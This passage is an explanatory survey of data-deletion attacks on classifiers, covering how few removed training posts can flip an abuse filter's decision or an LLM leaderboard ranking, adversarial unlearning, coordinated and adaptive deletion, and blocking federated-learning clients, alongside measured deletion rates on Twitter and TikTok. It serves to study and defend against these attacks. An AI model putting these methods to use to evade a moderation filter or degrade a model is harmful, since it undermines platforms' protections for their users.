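The number of texts that had to be removed also varied widely around the averages. For many film reviews and essays, removing a few dozen training texts was enough to change the decision, and for some, removing just one was enough. Besides the "sex drugs and show tunes" review, Yang and colleagues describe a student essay about a brave cyclist that deserved an A but didn't get one from the BERT version. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the grade to an A.

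Both of these flips corrected a mistake, but the table counts them with the harmful ones. The word-count model misclassified 21% of the film reviews. Mistakes tend to lie near the boundary, where predictions flip more easily, so the share of correct decisions that an attacker could overturn is probably lower than the table suggests.

The hate speech average also combines flips from hateful to harmless with flips in the other direction, which Yang and colleagues don't report separately. To make the classifier label a hateful post harmless, an attacker would mainly have to remove other hateful posts, and the training set has only about 1,060 of them. If all 415 posts in an average set were hateful, the attacker would have to remove 39% of the hateful posts.

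An attacker who can delete more posts might prefer the simpler algorithm, because its sets are larger but flipped the decision more often. For hate speech with word counts, retraining confirmed a flip for 65% of all test posts, compared with 60% for the iterative algorithm. For tweets with BERT features, the figures were 73% and 68%.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Even a confident prediction can have a small removal set. In the Naive Bayes forum, the coded-insult comment started with a 79% probability of abuse, but the decision flipped after 16 deletions because nearly all the evidence of abuse came from 20 posts.

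Suppose a second comment contains a common insult that appears in 200 abusive comments and 18 acceptable ones. Its weight is 2.36, almost the same as the first insult's 2.35. If the rest of the comment again adds −1.0, the classifier gives it about an 80% chance of being abusive. Changing this decision takes 150 deletions. The two comments have nearly equal probabilities because their insults are equally strong evidence of abuse, but the classifier learned the common insult from ten times as many posts.

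### Economics papers, photographs and votes

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, had already looked for small parts of a dataset whose removal would reverse a published economics finding. Their method is much like the simpler algorithm, which Yang and colleagues developed independently. In several economics papers, removing less than 1% of the data reversed a finding. In a study of small loans in Mexico, removing one household out of 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profits. Other findings survived the removal of 5% or 10% of the data.

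Broderick and colleagues trace the fragility to a weak signal in noisy data and show that it can occur without outliers or a badly chosen model. The usual standard error shrinks as more data of the same kind is added, but the effect of removing the worst 1% doesn't. If the same holds for a forum's filter, a filter trained on more posts will still be vulnerable to losing a fixed share of them. The attack will take more work, though, because 0.5% of 2,000 posts is 10 and 0.5% of two million is 10,000.

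An even smaller removal changed a ranking of language models. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site calculates the ranking with a form of logistic regression, in which the difference between two models' scores gives the probability that one beats the other. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top two models, both versions of GPT-4, swapped places when two of 57,477 votes were removed from a historical dataset and the scores were recalculated.

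In those two votes, the version that had been second lost to far weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Both results were very unlikely given the models' scores, so each vote had a high loss and strongly affected the ranking. MT-bench, which uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions, was more robust. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

Huang, Shen and colleagues confirmed every change by recalculating the ranking, but they weren't studying an attack. They used the whole dataset to choose the votes whose removal would do the most damage. A ranking is also easy to change when two models have nearly equal scores, much as a filter's decision is easy to change when a comment scores just above the threshold.

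*Datamodels* (2022) reports similar fragility in neural networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. Its method trains many networks on random parts of the training set, then fits a linear formula that predicts, from the images a network was trained on, how firmly it will classify a given test image. The training images with the largest weights in the formula are the candidates for removal.

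For half of the 300 test images, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to cause a mistake. For a fifth, fewer than 40 were enough. Retraining confirmed the mistake for over 90% of the 300. The best older search method tested needed more than 600 removals to flip a fifth of the images, about fifteen times as many. The sets that Yang and colleagues found may also be much larger than necessary, because their search relied on influence estimates too. But the better search requires training thousands of networks before the attacker deletes anything.

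Removing examples is also less effective than mislabelling them, because it takes evidence away without adding false evidence. In *Datamodels*, mislabelling 35 training images was enough to flip the predictions for half of the test images, compared with 250 for removal. For text, *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) found that relabelling less than 2% of the training data could usually flip a prediction, but someone who can only delete posts can't relabel them.

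### How a search misses the worst set

Methods that add up individual influences can overlook a small group of examples that matter only together. Huang, Burt and colleagues show this with 1,000 points that follow a downward trend and 10 distant points that tilt the overall trend upwards. Removing all ten reverses the slope, but removing only one changes little because the other nine keep the trend upward. Methods that added up separate effects selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and removing those didn't reverse the slope.

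A stepwise search handles this case better. It removes the most influential example, refits the model, recalculates the influence of each remaining example and then chooses the next one to remove. Huang, Burt and colleagues tested searches on linear regression with artificial and real data, and only the stepwise kind passed every test. Hu and colleagues compared stepwise and one-pass searches on three real datasets, using linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network. The sets found by the stepwise search were more influential on average at every set size they tried.

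It can still fail, as in Konrad and Kuschnig's five-point illustration, because it never puts an example back. Yang and colleagues' iterative algorithm has a related weakness, since it can only shrink the set from its first pass and can't later add a post that looked unimportant at the start.

Konrad and Kuschnig have solved the problem exactly for a single coefficient in a linear regression. Their algorithm scores each example as its pull plus η times its curvature, with η starting at zero. It selects the *k* examples with the highest scores and calculates how much removing them would change the coefficient. That change becomes the new η, and the algorithm repeats until the selection stops changing. Each round takes one pass through the data, whereas trying every set of 10 among 100 examples would take about 200 days at a millionth of a second per set. The method depends on an exact formula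 for the coefficient, which logistic regression doesn't have.

These failures matter more to the defender than to the attacker. An attacker who finds a set of 18 posts when 16 would have been enough makes two unnecessary deletions, but a defender who finds no set under 100 and declares the decision safe may have missed a set of 16.

### Do the findings hold for fine-tuned language models?

Many current text classifiers are pretrained language models that an operator has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own labelled examples. Yang and colleagues' BERT results don't cover this case, because BERT itself wasn't fine-tuned.

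Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, tested a fine-tuned BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test examples that the model had classified correctly, they removed the same-label training examples that seemed most important and retrained the model. These removals caused more errors than random ones. An influence-based method tended to do best when they removed few examples, and their own methods caught up as they removed more. So damaging removals can still be chosen when the whole model adapts to the training data.

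*DATE-LM* (2025) includes a similar test on language models that had learned false facts, for example that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. Removing the ten highest-ranked training examples for each subject and retraining made the false answers less frequent. Removing so few probably had an effect because few examples had taught each falsehood. Many more posts would teach an abuse filter how to classify a common insult.

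Choosing the right examples is less reliable in larger models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the curvature and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged. More fundamentally, they argue that a change in a model's weights doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour.

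A newer method avoids some of these problems by tracing influence back through every step of training. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, several times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training examples. Their predictions of the resulting losses had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true values, while older methods did no better than guessing.

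An attacker would find such high accuracy hard to reproduce. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the starting weights and the order of the training examples, which an outsider can't control. They removed random subsets rather than the most damaging ones, and across their experiments the predictions became less accurate as they removed more data. For each test text, the method also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that the calculation can overflow over thousands of pretraining steps, and that even the stabilised scores need to be checked by retraining.

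Fixing the randomness matters because retraining a neural network can change its predictions even when no posts have been removed. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) took 40 comments that a BERT toxicity classifier had misclassified with probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7. Retraining on the same data corrected 30% of them. The experiment then blanked out the most harmful word in each of 200 selected training comments and retrained the classifier. This corrected 70% of the mistakes with one selection method and 30% with another, which would have seemed to work if the paper had not also measured the effect of retraining alone.

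Some decisions by fine-tuned models probably also depend on a small part of the training data. The set sizes in the table don't carry over to these models, because they come from linear classifiers and none of these language-model experiments measures how many posts must be deleted to flip a decision by a fine-tuned abuse filter.

### From a small set to a working attack

Even if removing 2% of the posts would flip a decision, an attacker could not necessarily flip it that way in practice. The attacker would need to identify those posts, get all of them withdrawn, count on nothing else changing before the retraining, and gain enough from the flip to justify the effort.

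Access is a bigger obstacle for the attacker than computing power. Using word counts, Yang and colleagues' iterative algorithm took about 1.5 seconds per tweet on a desktop processor. But the algorithm needs the training texts, their labels and the model's weights, which an ordinary forum member doesn't have. Someone without them could delete the posts most similar to the target text. When Yang and colleagues tried this on film reviews, it changed the predictions less than removing the same number of reviews chosen by estimated influence.

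The search also ignores who wrote the posts, so those in a removal set may come from dozens of people who don't want to delete anything. Yang and colleagues point out that a prediction may have several different removal sets, and the attacker can use any of them, not just the smallest. But deleting only part of a set may not change the prediction. In the forum example, the filter still blocked the comment after 10 of the 16 deletions.

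In these experiments, the researchers removed the chosen examples and left the rest of the training set unchanged, but a working forum gains new posts between retrainings. After the sixteenth deletion, the coded-insult comment scored −0.08, just low enough to get through. If moderators labelled one new abusive comment containing the insult before the forum retrained, the score would rise to +0.10 and the filter would block it again. An attacker would need to delete more posts than the minimum to allow for this, and with a neural network they'd also need a margin for the randomness of training.

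Even a successful attack may change only one decision. Yang and colleagues calculated a separate set of posts to delete for each test text, so their figures don't show how many other decisions deleting that set would change. A spammer who wants to get one message through can usually reword it, which is much easier than getting 177 or 415 posts deleted. Deletion makes more sense when the same few posts support many decisions, as the 20 comments containing the coded insult did.

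## What the deleting party must know, own and coordinate

Someone trying to degrade a forum's filter has far less access to the data and the model than Yang and colleagues did. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* lists four limits on such a party: how many items it can get removed, what share of the training set it can pick from, what it knows about the model, and what it knows about the training data. It also matters whether the party sees the updated model between deletions.

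### Control, budget, knowledge and timing

A party can delete only the posts it controls, normally its own and those of people who cooperate. In the coded-insult example, a member who wrote 12 of the 20 abusive posts could delete them all and still need four more deletions to reach the 16 that let the comment through.

The attacker in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining* (2024) works under the same restriction. They pose as an ordinary contributor and ask the owner to make the model forget certain records, but they can't alter the training data or the inputs the model later receives. They also try to keep the model's overall performance intact so the owner doesn't notice the bias their requests introduce.

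Some Twitter accounts delete far more tweets than others. *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020) cites an earlier estimate that a typical user deletes 1 to 1.6 tweets a day. The accounts that led "follow trains", a scheme for building partisan follower networks, deleted at least 420 a day on average. *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts over 30 days in 2021. It excluded accounts that deleted fewer than ten tweets in a day. Among the rest, the median was 16 deletions on a typical day, while 0.04% of accounts deleted at least 3,200, probably with software.

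At 16 deletions a day, removing the 415 posts in an average removal set for hate speech would take almost a month. The busiest accounts could delete them in an hour or two, but only if they had written all 415.

The deleting party may know nothing about the model, see how it classifies particular texts, or have its weights. Knowledge of the training set is separate, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* calls a party without it "blind". In the paper's experiments, all on images, a party that knew the model's parameters was much stronger than a blind one. When the operator retrained from scratch, blindly removing a random 30% of the training images barely changed accuracy on any of the three datasets.

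*How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine unlearning, distinguishes attackers who submit all their requests at once from those who spread them out to do more damage and attract less attention. Spreading requests out also lets an attacker react to changes in the model, but the attacker may just follow a list made at the start.

During the attack, other people also delete posts for their own reasons. Their requests could increase the damage or unintentionally reduce it, and *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* does not establish which is more likely.

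### Adaptive and collective deletion

Cianfarani and Cohen analyze how much knowledge and timing help a deleting party that wants to raise the classifier's error as much as it can with at most *k* deletions. They ask how much more the party can raise the error if it deletes adaptively, collectively or both.

Adaptive deletion means choosing later deletions after seeing how earlier ones changed the model. A nonadaptive party may study the original model, but it chooses every deletion before making the first.

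Collective deletion means choosing deletions with knowledge of the whole training set, for instance by coordinating with other contributors. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance authors who vote on whether all members should have their novels removed from a language model. They contrast this with a medical study whose participants don't know who the others are, so each has to decide from their own data and whatever they can learn from the model.

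They call this second kind of deletion individual. A fixed rule scores every post based on the post and the versions of the model released so far, and the post with the highest score is deleted first. The rule can't take the rest of the training set as input.

In both cases, the deleting party can delete any post in the training set, up to the budget, so "individual" here doesn't mean one person with a few posts. The comparison therefore isolates the value of information. Most real attackers would be stopped by their lack of control over the posts, which the comparison leaves out.

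### Packing a knapsack with subgroups

The analysis uses the earlier model of memorised subgroups, in which the classifier forgets a subgroup only once all its posts are deleted. If subgroup *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of all texts and has *nᵢ* posts in the training set, deleting all *nᵢ* posts raises the error rate by *pᵢ*/2, and deleting fewer leaves it unchanged.

The party therefore has to choose which subgroups to delete entirely, making the total of *pᵢ*/2 as large as possible while keeping the total of *nᵢ* to at most *k*. This is the knapsack problem, in which someone picks the most valuable combination of items that fits within a bag's weight limit. Each subgroup is an item, its number of posts (*nᵢ*) is its weight, and the error its deletion adds (*pᵢ*/2) is its value.

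Suppose a training set of 500 posts includes 25 about coins, 15 about stamps and 15 about medals. Coins make up 5% of future texts, and stamps and medals 3% each. A party that can delete 30 posts and starts with the biggest topic deletes the 25 about coins, which raises the error rate by 2.5 percentage points, and wastes its last five deletions. Deleting all the posts about stamps and medals instead uses all 30 deletions and raises the error rate by 3 points.

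A collective party can work out which subgroups to delete because it knows how many posts each one has. Individuals know how common each subgroup is in general, but the number of posts in this particular training set varies by chance. Cianfarani and Cohen draw that number from a Poisson distribution, the standard one for random counts. Individuals learn a subgroup's size only after deleting its last post, when the model's accuracy falls.

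### What coordination is worth

An example with two subgroups shows the difference between collective and individual deletion. Each subgroup makes up half of all texts, the training set has about 1,000 posts, and the deletion limit is 500. By chance, one subgroup might have 480 posts and the other 515. A collective party deletes the 480. Individuals can't tell which subgroup is smaller, so half the time they pick the larger one, and the 15 posts left after they reach the limit are enough to keep the classifier accurate.

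In a large training set, each subgroup has about an even chance of fitting within the budget.

| Subgroups that fit within the budget | Probability | Collective party succeeds | Individuals succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 1/4 | Always | Always |
| Only one of the two | 1/2 | Always | Half the time |
| Neither | 1/4 | Never | Never |
| Overall | | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Deleting both would take about 1,000 deletions, so that never happens. Success raises the error rate from zero to 1/4, since the classifier guesses on half of all texts and gets half of those wrong. The collective party succeeds with probability 3/4, so it adds 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16 to the error rate on average. Individuals succeed with probability 1/2, so they add 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. Coordination therefore makes the expected damage 1.5 times as large.

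This advantage depends heavily on the budget. With 540 deletions instead of 500, either subgroup almost always fits within the budget, and the expected damage is about 25 percentage points for the collective party and 24 for individuals. With 460, the expected damage is only about 1.8 points for the collective party and 0.9 for individuals. Knowing the exact numbers is most useful when the budget is just about large enough.

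Watching the model doesn't help individuals do as well as a coordinated group in this example. Cianfarani and Cohen prove that someone who has started deleting from one subgroup should never switch to the other halfway, because each deletion leaves less of the first subgroup to delete while the other stays the same size. The ratio therefore stays at 3/2, which is a lower bound on how much coordination can help in their model. They leave the upper bound open.

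Most forum members could not come close to deleting half the training set. Real classifiers also gradually lose the ability to recognize a topic, as the forum's filter did with the coded insult, so a party that deleted too few posts would still do some damage. Misjudging the size of a subgroup therefore probably matters less in practice than in the model.

### When it helps to watch the model

When an operator retrains from scratch, a collective party cannot improve its best possible result by choosing deletions adaptively, because the final model depends only on which posts remain. A party that knows the whole training set can compare every possible set of *k* deletions before it starts and choose the worst for the operator. Cianfarani and Cohen prove this for any learning algorithm and any measure of performance, not just for memorised subgroups. They assume unlimited computing power, which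 no real party has.

Individuals can gain something by choosing the order of subgroups as they go rather than fixing it in advance, because the model's responses show them how much of the budget each subgroup used up. Cianfarani and Cohen demonstrate this with a training set of about 50 posts, a budget of 40 deletions and three subgroups, two of which make up about 41% of texts each and the third about 18%. A party might begin with one of the common subgroups, which should have around 20 posts. If it has only 16, the remaining 24 deletions will probably be enough for the other common subgroup. If it has 28, the party has 12 deletions left and should go for the rare subgroup.

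The best rule of this kind did about 6.4% more damage than the best fixed order. A computer search over possible settings found this example, so larger gains may exist. When the search used a training set of about ten posts and a budget of eight deletions, the largest gain found was only 1.1%. In both cases the party could delete about 80% of the data.

### Deleting by Shapley value

Finding the best set of deletions is too hard for a realistic classifier, so Cianfarani and Cohen tested a heuristic based on data Shapley values. A post's data Shapley value is its average contribution to accuracy. Imagine building up the training set one post at a time, in random order, and retraining after each addition. The value is the change in accuracy when the post arrives, averaged over all possible orders. For post *j* in a training set *D* of *n* posts, this works out as

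φⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ [*h*(*S* with *j*) − *h*(*S*)] / C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)

where *h*(*S*) is the accuracy of a model trained on *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* of the other posts. The divisor C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of such sets with the same size as *S*, so that each size counts equally.

In their experiment, Cianfarani and Cohen trained ResNet18, an image-recognition network, on 25,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 and deleted 9,000 of them (36%) in batches of 1,000. Exact Shapley values for ResNet18 would have taken far too long to compute, so they used those for a simpler classifier, which labels each picture according to its ten nearest neighbours.

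Retraining after 9,000 random deletions gave an accuracy of 83.2%. Deleting the pictures with the highest Shapley values gave 81.6%, only slightly lower. But when Cianfarani and Cohen recomputed the values as the deletions went on, accuracy fell to 62.7%.

That is consistent with the proof that adaptivity doesn't help a fully informed party, because the proof is about the best possible list and the Shapley ranking isn't that list. Cianfarani and Cohen show this with a training set of three posts. One comes from subgroup A, which makes up a third of all texts, and two come from subgroup B, which makes up the rest. With a budget of one deletion, deleting the A post would raise the error rate by 1/6, while deleting a B post would leave it unchanged because the other B post remains.

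Yet all three posts have the same Shapley value, 1/6. The A post adds 1/6 to accuracy whenever it arrives. A B post adds 1/3, but only if it arrives before the other B post, which happens half the time. The two copies share the credit for B, so the ranking doesn't distinguish a post the model needs from one that has a duplicate.

Once one of the B posts is deleted, the value of the other doubles to 1/3. A list fixed at the start still has it at 1/6, while a recomputed list moves it to the top. Pictures probably also became more important as similar ones were deleted, and only the recomputed values reflected this. Cianfarani and Cohen suggest that the Shapley method benefits from recomputing because it ranks pictures by their importance to accuracy, which is also what the experiment measures. Two other rules gained nothing from recomputing. One deleted the pictures that the network classified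 most confidently, and the other deleted those whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect.

A party needs the training data to get this benefit, but it doesn't have to watch the operator's model. With the full training set, it could retrain its own copies, recompute the values after each batch and then submit the finished list all at once. Cianfarani and Cohen also tried an individual version, which calculated each picture's value from a separate sample of CIFAR-10, but it did less damage than deleting at random. They blame the noise from using a single sample, and they expect that a better estimate could beat random deletion in at least some settings.

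The effect also depended on how the operator removed the pictures. SCRUB is an approximate unlearning method that trains a "student" network to imitate the original model, except on the deleted data. With SCRUB, accuracy fell only slightly or not at all. The fixed Shapley list did no visible damage even after 9,000 deletions, and recomputing made a much smaller difference than it did with retraining. Another approximate method, which fine-tunes the network on the deleted pictures with random labels, gave results closer to those of retraining. Accuracy alone can't show whether SCRUB resists the attack better or leaves more of the deleted pictures' influence in the network.

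These results are averaged over four runs of one network on one image dataset, with an operator who did not try to replace the missing data, so they can't be converted into an expected loss for a spam filter. Still, the gap between 81.6% and 62.7% suggests that tests using a fixed ranking can badly underestimate what a well-informed party could do.

### Suppressing other people's contributions

A party with few posts of its own might instead try to keep other people's data out of the model. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) studied an attack of this kind in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*. In federated learning, contributors keep their data on their own devices, called clients. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients, which train it on their data and send back the changes. The server then averages these changes to update the model.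 An attacker who controls part of the network can block the updates from selected clients, so the model stops learning from their data. This isn't strictly a deletion attack, because nobody withdraws any data.

The attacker in the study wants to worsen the shared model's performance on one class but doesn't know which clients hold examples of it. To find them, the attacker tests the model on sample texts from that class before and after each round. If performance improves, the attacker gives every client that took part a share of the credit. Over many rounds, the clients that hold the class tend to accumulate the most credit. This works even when encryption hides the individual updates, as long as the attacker can see which clients took part and receives the shared model.

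The only text dataset of the three was DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia articles in 14 categories. Severi and colleagues spread the articles over 60 clients, 15 of which held articles in the target category. With encrypted traffic, the attacker correctly identified ten of the 15 on average after 30 rounds. Blocking five clients identified this way cut accuracy on the target category from 53% to 6%. Blocking five clients at random left it at 54%, since on average only one or two of them would have held articles in that category.

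A category that the model had learned better was just as vulnerable. Its accuracy fell from 87% to 17% when the attacker could read the updates, and to 22% when they were encrypted. In the first case, accuracy on the full test set fell only from 96% to 91%. A 70-point loss in one of 14 equally common categories lowers overall accuracy by five points, so the other 13 can hardly have lost any accuracy.

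The attacker never saw the articles on the clients' devices. Watching the model change substituted for knowing the training data, a much larger benefit than the 6% in Cianfarani and Cohen's example. But federated learning shows participants an unusual amount, because each of them gets a new copy of the model every round. A forum member sees only some of the filter's decisions, and the filter may change once a month.

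As a defence, Severi and colleagues had the server use the same method to find the most helpful clients and then pick them twice as often. This raised accuracy on the second category from 17% to 96%. That was higher than before the attack, probably because so few clients held the category. The server needs its own examples of the category, so it has to know which categories to watch. It also needs some helpful clients to remain. The attacker had blocked only five of the 15 clients that held the category, and in a separate test where all 15 were missing from the start, the model never learned it.

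### One author, a community and many accounts

An author who wrote nearly all the examples of a class has little need to coordinate with others. One widely used hate speech dataset contains 16,907 tweets labelled racist, sexist or neither. In *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, Klubička and Fernández (2018) found that a single user had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets still available in May 2017. Two other users had written 2,284 of the 3,126 sexist ones.

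The dataset's creators published only the tweets' ID numbers, so anyone who wanted to use it had to download the texts from Twitter. In 2017, only about 1% of the racist tweets had disappeared. Chaudhry and Lease later could find just 6 of the 1,851 for *You Are What You Tweet* (2020), so they dropped the racist class and trained their classifier to recognise only sexism.

There is no sign that anyone meant to sabotage the dataset. The same thing could happen if a prolific author closed their account or Twitter suspended it. But the case shows that one person's posts can make up almost an entire class, and that person could remove it by deleting them, without seeing the rest of the training set. They would only have to be right that few others had posted anything similar.

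Such extreme concentration may be unusual, because the dataset's creators searched Twitter for slurs and other hostile terms and then picked out a few prolific users. Losing a dominant author may also do less harm than one would expect from the numbers, since a classifier partly learns that author's habits. Chaudhry and Lease's baseline classifier caught 66% of sexist tweets when the same authors appeared in the training and test data, but 33% when all the test authors were new.

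A community has to coordinate to do the same. If six members wrote 18 of the 20 abusive posts containing the coded insult, three each, none of them could do much damage alone, and the comment wouldn't get through until the last of the six began deleting. By pooling their posts, they gain control and learn how many they have, but not how many other people have written. Cianfarani and Cohen leave cases like this, somewhere between individual and collective deletion, to future work.

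In data strikes, people coordinate to withhold data as a protest. People also coordinate deletion in manipulation campaigns. Torres-Lugo and colleagues identified 1,884 Twitter accounts in networks that repeatedly liked and unliked tweets before somebody deleted them, a pattern that can push content up Twitter's rankings. In most of these networks, one account deleted the tweets and several others liked them. These networks are evidence that groups can organise around deletion, but not that any group has pooled its posts to damage a classifier. Four months later, Twitter had suspended 20% of the accounts. Suspended accounts could still delete their tweets, so suspension doesn't necessarily end the risk.

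Fake accounts let one party act as a community without having to persuade anyone. In *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (2019), Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues found more than 108,000 accounts that had helped create over 19,000 fake trending topics on Twitter. In each attack, a single operator had many accounts post the same keyword at about the same time and then delete the tweets. Some accounts were bots, while others belonged to real people whose logins the attackers had obtained. To study the attacks, Elmas and colleagues signed up their own account for a scheme offering free followers, and the attackers used that account to post 563 tweets in six months.

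One party that controls hundreds of accounts could therefore make a topic look better protected than it is. The tweets in these attacks usually disappeared within minutes. That was long enough to create a fake trend, but a filter can't come to depend on posts that vanish before the operator collects its training data. For a deletion attack, the attackers would have to leave their posts up until the filter had learned something from them that it hadn't learned from genuine posts. The prolific author and the community already have such posts, while someone with newly created fake accounts has to plant them first.

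## What ordinary deletion does to text classifiers

People delete posts all the time for reasons unrelated to classifiers. They regret a joke, close an account or clear out everything older than a year. Platforms remove posts too. A deletion attack has to do more damage than this ordinary deletion, whose effect depends more on which posts disappear than on how many.

### Random, feature-dependent and label-dependent deletion

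Deletion is random if every post is equally likely to be removed, whatever its words or label. The loss of half a forum's archive in a disk failure is close to random.

In feature-dependent deletion, the chance that a post is deleted depends on a visible feature, such as a word or topic, but not on the post's class. For example, if members grow embarrassed about an insult, they may delete comments that quote it as readily as comments that use it to attack someone.

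In label-dependent deletion, a post's chance of being deleted depends on the label the classifier is meant to predict. This happens, for example, when moderators delete abusive comments and leave the rest.

The Naive Bayes forum of 1,000 abusive and 1,000 acceptable comments shows the difference. The table tracks the comment containing the common insult. That insult appears in 200 of the abusive comments and 18 of the acceptable ones.

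| Comments that leave | Number | Score of the new comment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.36 |
| Half of all comments, at random | 1,000 | +1.31 |
| Half of the comments with the insult, in both classes | 109 | +1.31 |
| Half of the abusive comments | 500 | +0.67 |

Deleting a random half of the comments hardly affects the insult's weight, because the insult is still about ten times as common in abusive comments as in acceptable ones. The deletion would matter more for a rare word. Anywhere from 6 to 14 of the 20 abusive comments with the coded insult might remain, so chance would have a larger effect on that word's weight.

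Label-dependent deletion moves the whole boundary. If a share *s*₁ of the abusive comments survives and a share *s*₀ of the acceptable ones, every comment's score changes by about

ln(*s*₁ / *s*₀)

With half of the abusive comments gone, that is ln(0.5) = −0.69, whether or not a comment contains the insult.

A deletion attack can have a larger effect with fewer deletions because it picks posts that share both a word and a label. In the coded-insult example, 18 deletions lowered the comment's score by 1.94, nearly three times as much as the 500 deletions in the table. Ordinary deletion sometimes removes such posts too, for instance when a platform suspends the person who wrote most of the examples of one kind of abuse.

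### How much text disappears

Most of the evidence comes from Twitter (now X), where anyone who rebuilt a shared dataset from its tweet IDs could see how many tweets were missing.

The largest of these studies, *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets* (Zubiaga, 2017), re-examined 30 datasets containing 147 million tweets about events between 2012 and 2016, such as Hurricane Sandy and the Brexit campaign. In May 2016, 81.4% of the tweets were still available, though the share fell below 70% for some datasets after four years. A larger share of the vocabulary survived, 86.5% of distinct words, because many words in the deleted tweets also appeared in the remaining ones. Zubiaga concluded that the surviving text was largely representative of the original, although the users who posted it were not. This suggests that deletion has little effect on common words, but the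 comparison covers the whole vocabulary at once, so losing one coded insult would hardly change the result.

Elmas (2023), in *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies*, found heavier and more lopsided losses. Of 3.48 million random tweets from 2020, 61% were still available in October 2021. For tweets about the QAnon conspiracy theory, the figure was 15%, after Twitter announced that it had suspended 70,000 accounts promoting it. In a set of tweets about immigration, 65.5% of those portraying immigrants as victims survived, but only 45.6% of those portraying them as threats. The same deletions can harm one classifier and not another, because the uneven loss of immigration tweets is feature-dependent for a classifier that sorts tweets by topic but close to label-dependent for one that detects hostility to immigrants.

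Hate speech datasets tend to lose posts quickly. Evans, Moniz and Coheur (2024), in *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing*, checked 127,491 tweets from three datasets of hate speech and sexism and found 45.6% of them unavailable. Of 7,210 tweets labelled as benevolent sexism, 2,411 remained, and most of those were retweets, leaving 631 different texts. Bianchi, Hills and colleagues (2022), in *It's Not Just Hate*, estimated that about a quarter of the 40,000 tweets on immigration they had collected in 2020 and 2021 were already gone.

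Politicians' tweets last longer. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) reports that 8,616 of 10,000 tweets from a database of parliamentarians were still accessible in April 2023. Downloading stopped at 10,000 because Twitter changed its data access terms and made further downloads too expensive. That change also helps explain why there are few newer measurements.

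One of the best recent studies of deletion still uses tweets from before Twitter changed owners. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label a sample of all the tweets posted on one day in September 2022, then checked five months later which were still up. By then 56.5% of scams and 50.0% of adult content had gone, but only 20.4% of hateful tweets. Hateful tweets were only 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than others, depending on which other differences Tonneau and colleagues adjusted for. These estimates are rough because the sample contained just 706 hateful tweets, but the results suggest that deletion on Twitter depended strongly on the label for a scam filter and hardly at all for a hate speech filter.

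The most recent figures are for TikTok videos rather than text. For *PoliTok-DE*, Ruiz, Nanz and colleagues (2025) collected 743,588 posts about the German federal election of February 2025. When they checked again in June 2026, 39.7% had disappeared. Posts that mentioned the right-wing party AfD made up 42.6% of the collection but 49.8% of the posts that disappeared, so about 46% of the AfD posts disappeared, compared with about 35% of the others.

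None of these studies followed the training set of a working filter, but they show that a live platform can lose about 20% to 40% of its posts within a year or two. That is far more than the 1% to 4% that Yang and colleagues typically had to remove to flip a single decision, so an operator can't recognise an attack by the number of deletions alone.

### Who removes the posts

Authors and platforms each account for a large part of the losses.

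| Missing posts | Platform action | Deletion | Switch to private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets on various topics, 2019 onwards (Elmas) | 54% | 34% | 10% |
| Hate speech and sexism datasets (Evans and colleagues) | 43% | 47% | 10% |
| Hateful tweets from 2022 (Tonneau and colleagues) | 42% | 58% | Not counted |
| German election posts on TikTok (Ruiz and colleagues) | 33% | 67%, including private posts | |

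For the tweets, "platform action" means that Twitter had suspended the account. The deletion column may also include some tweets that Twitter took down, because Twitter's data didn't distinguish them from tweets that users deleted themselves, as Tonneau and colleagues point out. Ruiz and colleagues inferred the split for TikTok from the status codes of missing posts.

Whether posts are lost to suspensions or to deletion by their authors matters for a classifier because a suspension removes everything an account has posted, while an author can delete one post and keep the rest. Suspensions also follow the platform's rules, so they are more likely to remove the abusive posts that an abuse filter has to learn to recognize. In Elmas's data, suspensions caused only 15% of the losses among tweets about Kobe Bryant's death, but most of the losses for QAnon.

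### Vaccine tweets before and after

*Vax-Culture* (Zarei, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) labelled 6,373 tweets about vaccines from September 2021 to March 2022. About nine months after the collection ended, roughly 73% were still available. Among these, the share of anti-vaccine tweets had fallen from 43.8% to 38.6%, and the pro-vaccine share had risen from 40.5% to 45.4%. These figures imply that about 64% of the anti-vaccine tweets survived, compared with 82% of the pro-vaccine ones.

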